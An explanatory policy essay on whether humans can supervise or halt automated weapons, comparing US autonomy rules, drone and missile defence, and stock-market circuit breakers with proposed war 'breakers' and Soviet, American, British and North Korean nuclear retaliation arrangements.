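The directive also allows for some mistakes. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and says this doesn't mean never engaging targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the Pentagon must now report waivers to the defence committees in Congress, with the reasons and the expected duration. Few weapons may have needed a waiver, since Breaking Defense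 reports that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through the senior review.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The press doesn't seem to have covered a new version, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy.

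The memorandum gives some idea of the updated directive's direction. The White House wants military AI to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and its outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would satisfy this definition, since it doesn't require approval beforehand. The updated directive must also respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's broader aim of adopting AI faster.

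A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of rewriting the directive quickly. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to use their judgement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to the armed services committees with a more basic complaint, that the directive "can be rewritten anytime, with no vote in Congress" (ARI, 2026).

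The Senate committee's draft defence bill would put some of these rules into law. It would require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons, but NOTUS notes that it doesn't spell out what human judgement would involve. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Drone swarms

The original argument concerned a crew defending its own ship against a few fast missiles. Attack drones are often much slower. A propeller-driven drone of the type Russia fires at Ukraine flies at around 50 metres per second, so defenders who detect it by radar 5 kilometres away have 100 seconds to respond. That is plenty of time to approve one shot, but if fifty drones arrive together, the defenders have two seconds for each.

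The directive still counts a weapon as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and the machine then attacks its members. By the same reasoning, an officer could approve an attack on one particular swarm. But the group must be an actual set of objects, so "all drones of this model" would not qualify. Approving the group also does little to protect a friendly drone that has strayed into it.

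The 2023 revision also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels from senior review. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The change also weakens the moral argument, because the defence no longer has to protect anyone's life. In the threshold formula, *A* falls from the value of a ship's crew to the value of a robot, so the machine should need much stronger evidence before it fires near people.

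The revision also allows networked defence, in which the weapon and the base it protects are in different places, so the weapon's supervisor may no longer be within reach of the controls.

The Pentagon wants to buy and field counter-drone weapons faster. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform its lengthy approval process. Forces under drone attack have good reason to want these weapons sooner. But a supervised defence depends on judgements made before the fight, some of them during testing and approval.

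### Automated cyber response

Cyber defenders already let software act without a person's approval. When a program detects an intrusion, it can block the traffic or cut an infected computer off from the network in a fraction of a second. A mistake may do damage, for example if it disconnects a hospital's records, but an administrator can usually restore the connection later.

A counterattack is hard to reverse. Edward Snowden, the former National Security Agency contractor, told *Wired* in 2014 that the agency was working on a program called MonsterMind that could detect an incoming cyberattack and return fire automatically. He worried that the program might hit an innocent third party, because attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries. Even if a person could stop the program after its first strike, that would do little to help the owner of the computer it had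 already hit.

Directive 3000.09 excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so its senior review and its requirement to end an engagement that exceeds the commander's intentions do not apply to them. Other laws and orders still govern American cyber operations. The exclusion is odd if speed is the reason for supervision, since software can act faster than any missile.

### Golden Dome

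Golden Dome, the missile shield President Trump ordered in January 2025, would extend supervised defence into orbit. The order called for space-based interceptors that could hit missiles in their *boost phase*, while the rocket engines are still burning. In May 2025 the president said the shield would be fully operational in about three years.

The boost phase of an intercontinental missile lasts roughly three to five minutes. Take a missile that burns for 180 seconds. If satellites need 45 seconds to detect it and establish its course, and the nearest interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach it, the defenders have

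*180 − 45 − 100 = 35 seconds*

to decide and send the order. A missile that burns for 240 seconds would give them 95. These are illustrative figures, and more interceptors in orbit would shorten the flight and leave more time, at greater cost. A trained officer with authority to fire might manage a decision in 35 seconds, but a conference call with the president would not fit.

Designers could put the human on the loop, so that the system fires at anything matching the profile of an attack unless a person stops it. But early in flight, a missile can look much like a rocket carrying a satellite, and nobody yet knows where it will land. A mistaken shot could destroy another country's space rocket, perhaps with a crew aboard, or interfere with a missile test over that country's own territory. Its government might well see the shot as the start of a war.

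Advance rules could reduce the danger, for instance by exempting launches that governments have announced, but they would also have to cover an enemy that announces a satellite launch to disguise an attack. The directive's exemption for supervised defences doesn't clearly cover a system that defends a continent, because the exemption refers only to installations and platforms. Interceptors that choose their own targets would probably need the full senior review.

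### Is the supervision real?

Critics say that supervision at these speeds is nominal, because a person who has five seconds, sees only the computer's label and knows that hesitation could sink the ship will almost never intervene. In their view, the stop button mostly ensures that there is someone to blame. AI could extend the problem beyond air defence. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 raised the same concern about AI that helps to choose targets for attack, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

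Defenders of these systems concede much of this for the first shot. They reply that people made the important decisions about when and where to switch to automatic, and against what kinds of object. The supervisor's job is to notice that circumstances have changed and leave automatic mode, ideally before anything fires, or at least in time to stop a second mistake. They also doubt that mandatory approval would improve judgement, because an officer with five seconds to approve a shot would probably press the button, and one who froze might lose the ship.

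This view works well for a Phalanx gun on a warship in open water, where the rules are simple and the crew can change them at once. How well it works elsewhere depends partly on whether operators actually step in, and the cases of the Vincennes and of the Patriot batteries that shot down allied jets in 2003 give reason to doubt that they do. It also depends on how good the earlier decisions were. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that once the military fields a system, the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed". ARI wants Congress to demand evidence about oversight and known failures before the Pentagon awards a contract, and to make semi-autonomous operation the default.

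Anyone who defends automatic fire by arguing that people exercised their judgement beforehand should find that proposal hard to reject. If the operator has five seconds to stop the weapon, most of the human control comes from the people who tested it and wrote its rules. A programme that gives those people less time so that the weapon enters service sooner reduces that control.

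## The view that the halt should be automatic and held by an outside body

Defenders of weapons that fire automatically say that people make the important decisions before the fight. If so, people can also set a rule in advance for when the weapons must stop. American stock markets have had such a rule since 1988. Traders in a crash may be too fast, too confused or too keen to sell first to stop by themselves, so a body that isn't trading stops everyone. Some military writers want to copy this arrangement.

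### The 1987 crash

Between 13 and 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost almost a third of its value, with a fall of 22.6 per cent on the last day. President Reagan asked a task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady to find out why. Its report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) traced much of the selling to *portfolio insurance*, a strategy in which a fund limits its losses by selling mechanically as prices fall. Bad trade figures and a tax proposal started the decline. Funds using this strategy then sold because prices had dropped, their sales lowered prices further, and other investors sold early because they expected more of these sales.

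Suppose that every 1 per cent fall triggers enough selling to lower prices by a further *g* per cent. The total fall is then

*1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)*

A 1 per cent fall grows to 2 per cent when *g* is 0.5 and to 10 per cent when *g* is 0.9. If *g* reaches 1, the fall continues until buyers arrive or trading stops. A pause interrupts the series of falls, and it also lowers *g* if it attracts buyers.

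The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended circuit breakers for similar reasons. A pause gives investors time to think and lets bargain hunters see that sellers outnumber buyers. It also gives brokers time to settle their debts and confirm that everyone is solvent. A published limit may change behaviour before a crash, because funds can no longer assume they can sell enormous amounts at once. On 19 October, three portfolio insurers had tried roughly that, selling almost $2 billion of shares, and three sold index futures (contracts that track the price of a group of shares) equivalent to another $2.8 billion.

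The commission argued that a violent market stops even without a planned halt, in reply to the objection that halts trap people who want to get out. In October 1987 the New York Stock Exchange's order system clogged, phone lines jammed and some dealers barely responded. Investors therefore had a choice between planned halts and "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

The clogged order system also made the fall worse. Some traders normally bought index futures when they were cheaper than the matching shares, and sold the shares at a profit. Once they couldn't sell the shares, they stopped buying the futures. Futures prices then dropped well below share prices and pulled them down. The commission concluded that linked markets must halt together and that one agency should coordinate them, probably the Federal Reserve. John Phelan, who ran the New York exchange, agreed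 about the single agency but did not endorse more circuit breakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel’s Crash Analysis*. Washington instead left shares and futures under separate regulators, and the exchanges adopted the halts.

### Halting the whole market

In 1988 a group of senior officials proposed halting trading if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and again if it fell 400. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said the group did not wish "to interfere in an orderly market which happens to be weak" (Los Angeles Times, *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved the halts that October.

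A halt fixed in advance needs the same upkeep as a warship's rules for automatic fire, and these thresholds soon went out of date. Just before Black Monday, 250 points was about 11 per cent of the Dow. By the time a halt first took effect, in October 1997, regulators had raised the lower limit to 350 points, but that was a fall of only 4.5 per cent. They switched to percentages the next year. In 2012 they lowered the percentages, because the lowest one, 10 per cent, had been slightly too high to trigger a halt during the "flash crash" of May 2010. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made the current version permanent, gives this history.

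Under the current rule, every American stock and options exchange halts trading for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7 per cent below its previous close. The exchanges halt again at 13 per cent and close for the day at 20 per cent. According to the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the 7 and 13 per cent halts apply only until 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day. If the index falls 7 per cent and then, after trading reopens, falls to 12 per cent below the previous close, trading continues.

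Trading restarts with an auction in each share. The exchange collects orders to buy and sell, then looks for one price at which it can match them. At the New York exchange a human dealer can run the auction by hand if necessary.

Futures exchanges have matching limits. The broker StoneX's *limit up limit down* explains that the Chicago exchange CME sets its daytime limits on falls in stock-index futures at 7, 13 and 20 per cent. An industry task force recommended that index futures restart five minutes before a market-wide halt ends, which would give traders a price to go by before shares reopen. The SEC records that the futures markets made changes to do this. CME can also pause a single contract for a few seconds when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push its price too far.

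Nobody has to judge whether a 7 per cent fall is justified before trading stops, and no trading firm can ask for an exemption. That matters because exchanges earn fees from trading, and any exchange that stayed open while the others closed would win business. Trading firms also have to practise for a halt. For the NYSE's *MWCB Required Testing April 2026* (2026), participating firms had to attest that they could receive and process the messages that stop and restart trading, or had at least tried to.

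### One stock through the bands

A single share can collapse while the index hardly moves. Since 2013 the exchanges have dealt with this through the Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan, which sets a lower and an upper *price band* for each share and bars exchanges from trading it outside them. A central data service calculates the bands from a *reference price*, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It updates the reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1 per cent, and keeps each new price for at least 30 seconds. The bands are 5 per cent either side of the reference price for most large companies and 10 per cent for most smaller ones.

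Take a large company with a reference price of $25. Its bands are $23.75 and $26.25.

1. **11:00:00.** A burst of selling brings the lowest asking price down to $23.75. The share enters a *limit state*, in which traders can still deal at $23.75 but not below it.
2. **11:00:15.** If buyers had taken every share on offer at $23.75, or the sellers had withdrawn, trading would have carried on with new bands. Neither has happened, so the exchange that lists the share must declare a five-minute pause, and every other exchange has to stop too.
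3. **11:05:15.** The listing exchange tries to hold an auction. Suppose that it can't accept a price more than 5 per cent below the old band, which makes the minimum $22.56, but buyers and sellers would only meet at $22. The exchange widens the range and waits another five minutes.
4. **11:10:15.** The auction succeeds at $22. That becomes the new reference price, with bands at $20.90 and $23.10.

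The share has still lost 12 per cent. The bands only stretched the fall from perhaps a second to ten minutes, which gave people time to decide whether to buy at $22. Most limit states never lead to a pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states.

A share can fall steadily without triggering the bands. If it falls by 1 per cent every minute, its reference price falls too, and the share never trades more than about 3.5 per cent below that price. It can lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause. The market-wide halt doesn't have this gap, because it measures every fall from the previous day's close.

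If a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening a share, the plan's current text lets other exchanges resume trading it once the data service issues new bands, at least ten minutes after the pause began (SEC, *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026). Those bands are three times the normal width for the first 30 seconds. Cboe EDGX Exchange (2026) proposed a rule under which a halt officially starts when the listing exchange declares it, even if other exchanges receive the message late. Those exchanges can then review any trades made after the halt began and decide consistently which should stand.

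The exchanges have chosen not to have an automatic pause at night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows 20 per cent bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., with an expected start on 6 December 2026. The listing exchange may halt a share at its discretion, but the share then stays closed for the rest of the night. The exchanges were willing to stop trading automatically only where they had a reliable way to restart it, and they explained that too few people would be trading at night to hold a proper auction.

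### Controls on a single firm

Some controls stop one firm and leave the rest of the market open. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The broker's software must reject any order that would exceed a preset financial limit, or that looks like a mistake because of its price or size or because it repeats an earlier order. If a customer has used $9.5 million of a $10 million limit, the software blocks a new $1 million order. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't switch them off.

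If a faulty program gets past those checks, the exchange can still cut the firm off with a kill switch, though a kill switch does not reverse completed trades. American exchanges took more interest in kill switches after the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $450 million in 2012. Since 2018 the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. The venues must have a kill function too, for instance for when a member's own systems fail or a regulator suspends the member.

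| Control | Who or what triggers it | Who can override it | Who restarts trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | A fall in the S&P 500 | No trader or single exchange; the SEC has emergency powers | Each listing exchange, by auction |
| Single-stock pause | The listing exchange, which must act after 15 seconds | The listing exchange can replace it with a longer halt | The listing exchange, by auction |
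| Futures limits and pauses | The futures exchange's software | The futures exchange, within its rules | The futures exchange |
| Broker's order checks | The broker's software | The broker, but not the customer | The broker |
| Kill switch | The firm, or the exchange under agreed limits | Normally nobody until the block is lifted | The exchange, usually with the firm's consent |

### Circuit breakers for war

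In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre warned that financial regulators had installed circuit breakers against flash crashes but that "battlefields lack these fail-safes". The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an infantry battalion commander, a mathematician and a former bond trader, proposes building them. The proposal would combine measures such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons into an "escalation metric". If this metric rose too quickly, a breaker inside every autonomous weapon and AI decision aid would pause or reduce offensive action. Surveillance would stay on so that commanders could see what was happening. An arms treaty would make the breakers compulsory, and the paper cites the body that polices the chemical weapons ban as a precedent. Harvard's Belfer Center describes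 a simpler version in which automated warning systems pause an engagement when they detect risk factors.

Suppose two armies normally exchange fire ten times an hour, and their breakers trip at thirty. One army launches forty missiles in a surprise attack, all within a minute. Both breakers trip, but the attacker's missiles are already in the air, so the breakers mainly stop the defender's reply. An attacker could also advance slowly enough to stay under the limit, much as a share can lose a quarter of its value without leaving its price bands.

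The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law writers anticipate this problem. They would design the metric to detect subtler aggression and let defenders respond in proportion, and they accept that defenders may suffer some tactical defeats if this keeps a skirmish from becoming a war. But software that makes an exception for defenders has to identify the defender, and in most wars both sides claim to be defending themselves.

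They also concede that a circuit breaker depends on central control, which combat lacks. A stock exchange matches the trades, so it can stop them whether or not the traders cooperate. In war, the breaker would sit inside software that each army controls and could rewrite. Traders also all see the same share price, whereas an escalation metric would depend on troop numbers and sensor data that armies keep secret. Each side could honestly arrive at a different figure or feed in a false one.

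It would also be harder to make armies stop at the same moment. American brokers must generally keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, and a market halt has a single official start. A drone unit whose radio the enemy has jammed might keep attacking after a pause began, and the other side could easily take this for cheating. Exchanges can also cancel trades that go through too late, as they did with about 5,000 options trades after the market-wide halts of March 2020, according to the SEC. Nobody can undo a missile strike, and no regulator can fine an army or bar it from the battlefield.

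Reopening may be the hardest part of a trading halt to copy. An auction ends the halt by finding a price that buyers and sellers both accept, often within minutes. Two armies would have to negotiate what happens next, probably while one of them held ground it had just taken. The comparison works best when neither government wanted the fight and both would welcome an excuse to stop, and it works badly when one side planned the attack.

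### Limits a state can set alone

Supporters of military breakers can reply that a state doesn't need its enemy's permission to restrain its own machines. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law writers suggest that the Pentagon's AI office start by simulating escalation and testing breakers, which it could do without a treaty. Such limits are more like a broker's order checks than a market-wide halt, since a broker can cap its customers' orders whatever its competitors do. The Pentagon already has one such rule, which requires a weapon to break off or ask for instructions when it can't keep to its limits.

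A limit on only one side can be enough to end an accidental exchange. Suppose an air-defence battery may return fire across a border three times automatically, after which a senior headquarters must approve each shot. The opposing system fires first by mistake, and each system then fires once in reply to every shot from the other. The exchange ends after seven shots, four from the opponent and three from the battery, because the battery must wait for approval and the opposing system has no new shot to answer. If the opponent is attacking on purpose, its fire continues and the limit only delays the reply.

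The safety of a cap also depends on the type of action it limits. If a battery may intercept only twenty missiles automatically, an enemy who learns the number will send more. A cap on strikes into enemy territory is safer, since the battery can still defend itself while headquarters considers the next strike. The 1987 crash suggests that a partial halt doesn't always help, because the breakdown in share trading took buyers away from the futures market just when sellers there needed them. Similarly, a pause that grounded a state's interceptors along with its strike drones could make an attack more tempting.

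Someone also has to control the limit. A crew under fire has as much reason to lift it as a trader has to keep trading in the hope of recovering a loss. The broker rule addresses that temptation by not letting customers operate the controls, and an army could do the same by giving them to a headquarters away from the fighting. If the link to that headquarters failed, a fail-safe design would keep the limit in place. The crew could still shoot down incoming missiles, but after its third strike across the border it would have to wait for the link to return before striking again.

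## The view that no one should be able to halt retaliation

Some theorists of nuclear strategy regard the ability to halt retaliation as a weakness. An enemy might risk an attack if it thought it could prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting communications with the missile crews, or if it hoped the survivors would be unwilling to retaliate. These theorists would therefore make retaliation as hard to stop as possible and make sure the enemy knows it.

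### Why a halt might invite an attack

The threat of nuclear retaliation is useful only before an attack. Once the warheads have landed, retaliating would kill millions of people in the other country without saving those already killed at home, and it could provoke further strikes. A surviving leader might well decide against it, and an enemy who expects that has less to fear. According to a Soviet general who was present at an exercise in 1972, Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when officers asked him to push a button, and asked his defence minister whether this was "definitely an exercise" (National Security Archive, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, 2009).

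Leaders may fail to retaliate because they lose their nerve or because they are dead. A country can prepare for their deaths by appointing deputies, which keeps the decision with a person. Taking the decision away from people altogether makes sense only if the worry is that leaders will lose their nerve.

Herman Kahn took that idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) by imagining a computer connected to sensors across the United States and to enough bombs to kill everyone on Earth. If it detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, it would set off the bombs. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident and controllable. The doomsday machine did well on most of these criteria because nobody could bargain with it or frighten it, but it was not controllable. Any deterrent might fail one day, and if this one did,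 it would kill far too many people and give nobody a chance to reconsider. Kahn then asked how many deaths would be acceptable if killing everyone was not. The same question applies to a machine that would destroy only one country.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a less drastic way to make a threat believable, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people are in a rowing boat, and one threatens to tip it over unless the other rows. The other won't believe the threat, since both would drown. But if the first starts rocking the boat so that it might capsize, the danger is real even though neither wants to drown.

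A little algebra shows how much chance is enough. If an attacker would gain *G* from a first strike and lose *L* if the victim retaliated, the strike is a bad bet whenever the probability of retaliation, *q*, satisfies

*q > G / L*

If an attacker would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation as it would gain from attacking, a retaliation risk of just over 1 per cent should deter it. A general who might refuse to retaliate therefore barely weakens deterrence, unless the enemy is almost certain that the general will refuse. Certain retaliation matters more against an attacker who expects to destroy nearly all the victim's weapons, or who has little left to lose.

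Schelling's rower can also stop rocking the boat once the other person picks up the oars. If nobody can stop the danger, the opponent gains nothing by giving way.

### Whether people believe an automatic threat

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested part of this argument on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened at least one nuclear strike if NATO intervened. A randomly chosen group also read that an automatic system would launch if Russian sensors detected the intervention. The rest read that people controlled the launch.

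Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automatic threat. The politicians were nine points more likely to support backing down when faced with it, but on average did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of the risk, partly because nobody can reason with a computer. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a related experiment on 800 British citizens, argues that public reactions matter because a leader can back down more easily if voters are willing to give in.

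The effects are modest, and participants were told that the system existed. A real government would have to prove this to its enemy, but would be unlikely to reveal the source code. It would also have good reason to bluff, since pretending to have the system would avoid the risk of an accidental launch. In the scenario, Russia was also protecting territory it had conquered. If automation makes threats more credible, it helps invaders as well as countries that only want to deter attack.

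### A "dead hand" for the United States

The American proposal was a response to time pressure. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) warned that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They first considered three remedies: building forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on roads and railways; striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming; and placing weapons close to rivals, so that those rivals faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. They saw serious drawbacks in each and offered an AI system as a fourth option, while conceding that AI's failures "are numerous".

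Their later article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), describes the system in more detail. In peacetime, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president the relevant response already chosen. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons, find the closest scenario and itself authorise the response chosen for it. A president in a crisis could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy so.

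Lowther and McGiffin argue that this would be better than the present arrangement, which gives a president who has never rehearsed the decision under ten minutes to make it. They have a point about rehearsal, but a president can take part in exercises without an automatic mode. The closest scenario might also be a poor match for the real attack. The system would also launch on warning of incoming weapons, without waiting for the nuclear explosions that Soviet planners wanted as proof.

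Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before a warning went forward, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed. This check is sensible, but a doubtful warning would still leave a person only minutes to decide, which was the original difficulty. The proposal also doesn't quite remove the power to halt. A president who can switch the system to automatic can presumably switch it back, unless someone disables the switch.

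O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that the threat itself was exaggerated. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but it is slower over long distances, which gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can reach ports but not the command headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades.

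O'Brien also doubted that a machine could judge an attack. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player can always see where the pieces are. In a war, the enemy would feed false data to American sensors and destroy some of them. O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. These would make it harder to kill the leadership or cut it off, and leave the decision to people.

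### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union came closest to building a dead hand. Its Perimeter system addressed the fear that American missiles would kill the leaders in Moscow before they could order retaliation. Blair, the former launch officer who criticised launch on warning, described it in a newspaper article after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it (Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*). Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet command systems, gave *Wired* magazine a fuller account of its logic in 2009. Together they suggest this sequence:

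1. **Activation.** In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switches the system on. In Blair's version, the General Staff sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. Podvig links this step to the preliminary command.
2. **Looking for explosions.** Sensors check for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, such as shaking ground, radiation and a jump in air pressure.
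3. **Checking for survivors.** If the sensors report an explosion, the system tests its links to the General Staff. If a link still works and some time passes without further signs of attack, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system assumes that someone in authority is alive and shuts down.
4. **Transfer of authority.** If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the duty crew in a deep bunker, over the heads of the normal chain of command.
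5. **Command rockets.** The bunker's order goes out by low-frequency radio to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. They fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the launch order.
6. **Launch.** The nuclear missiles receive the order directly and fire without any action by their local crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair identified the launches as a rehearsal of this sequence. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, activated the radio station near Moscow, which sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed it to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

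The test is good evidence that the relay worked. It can't show who or what gave the order, because an American satellite could detect the rockets launching but not whether an officer in a bunker had pressed a button.

In Yarynich's account, the leaders could leave Perimeter off, a working link to the General Staff would shut it down, and the bunker crew could refuse to fire. He also thought it made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who had switched it on knew that an attack on the Kremlin would not prevent retaliation.

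### Whether it was ever fully automatic

Most of the other testimony comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former Soviet officials as the Cold War ended. The officials contradict one another.

| Witness | Position | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | A working system in which sensors would fire the command rockets and nobody needed to push a button |
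| Andrian Danilevich, 1992 | Former General Staff adviser on doctrine and strategy | Planners considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous |
| Vitalii Katayev, 1993 | Former senior adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee | A system in operation by the early 1980s, which leaders enabled in a crisis and sensors then triggered |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Former deputy director of a missile research institute | Surikov's team designed the sensor trigger, but the military leadership rejected it |
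| Bruce Blair, 1993 | American researcher who interviewed people on both sides | A small team carried out some mechanical steps and the rest was automatic |
| Valery Yarynich, 2009 | Retired Soviet officer who worked on command systems | Sensors and link checks passed authority to a crew, who then decided |

Korobushin and Katayev support each other less than they seem to because, according to the interview record, Korobushin spoke in Katayev's office, with Katayev joining in. They agreed that the system was normally off. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, Korobushin answered that the leadership would activate it only during a crisis. *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), a summary of Katayev's own interview, also describes leaders releasing a block on firing before the sensors could trigger anything. But in the conversation with Korobushin, Katayev remarked that his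 department had considered the whole early 1980s a crisis, so the system could have been active for years.

Surikov's account is more convincing, partly because it describes the failure of his own project. Surikov said that two senior officials approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of a trusted general. That general was Korobushin, who had told the same interviewer months before Surikov's interview that the system existed. Hines and colleagues infer that the rejection came after September 1984, when Akhromeev became chief. The command rockets could therefore have passed their November test while the automatic trigger was still only a design.

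A 1985 document supports Surikov. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". Leaders would activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) published the passage and concluded that the Soviet Union never built such a system. Belyakov would have had little reason to complain if one had already been running.

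Podvig draws the same conclusion in his newer paper. Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but it never won enough support among the leadership, and the command system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. This account fits the evidence better than stories of a working doomsday machine, but it doesn't settle how much freedom the crew had to decide. Officers with strict orders to launch once every condition was met might have behaved much like a machine.

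### What is unknown about today's system

The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still worked. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said it had been improved, but warned that it might become ineffective if the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The United States left the next year. Outsiders don't know how often Russia has switched Perimeter on, what its sensors now measure or whether the crew can refuse. Russia could have automated the crew's decision since the 1980s without satellites detecting the change.

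The uncertainty may suit Moscow, which can use the "Dead Hand" in threats without proving anything about it. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the system in an online quarrel with President Trump, who then announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

A country does not need an automatic trigger to preserve its ability to retaliate if its leaders are killed. The United States has used *pre-delegation*, which gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower approved such instructions in the late 1950s. According to Blair, commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements lasted until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair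 presumed in 1993 that they were still in force.

The American hardware resembled Perimeter's. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force always kept a general in the air aboard a command aircraft, Looking Glass, that could take over if the ground headquarters were destroyed. The Air Force also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that in 1977 the Soviet Union had developed "a similar but better system" to the American flying command posts.

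Pre-delegation leaves the decision to a person, who can still refuse to launch. But it also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war. A commander who has lost radio contact can't easily tell whether the president is dead or a transmitter is broken, which is why the further condition about explosions matters.

On taking office, each British prime minister handwrites *letters of last resort* to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, and the crews lock the letters in safes. A commander would open the letter only after concluding that an attack had destroyed the British government. Historians and former officials have described four likely instructions: to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use the commander's own judgement, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

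An enemy therefore can't know whether killing the prime minister would prevent retaliation, because the letter may order it and no one in London can cancel the letter after the attack. Retaliation isn't certain, though, since the prime minister may have chosen restraint in advance, and any order to fire would still depend on the crew to carry it out. By Schelling's arithmetic, that uncertainty should be enough to deter, but only because the submarine is likely to survive.

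North Korea has made the most explicit public commitment. Under its nuclear law of September 2022, if an attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance. "Automatically" could mean either that a computer launches the missiles or that officers have a standing order to do so.

In May 2026 several news organisations reported the automatic clause as new. Fox News quoted it as an "updated provision", and ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026) carried a report that the constitution now required automatic launch if a foreign attack killed Kim Jong Un. Article 89 of the revised constitution is milder. It gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation.

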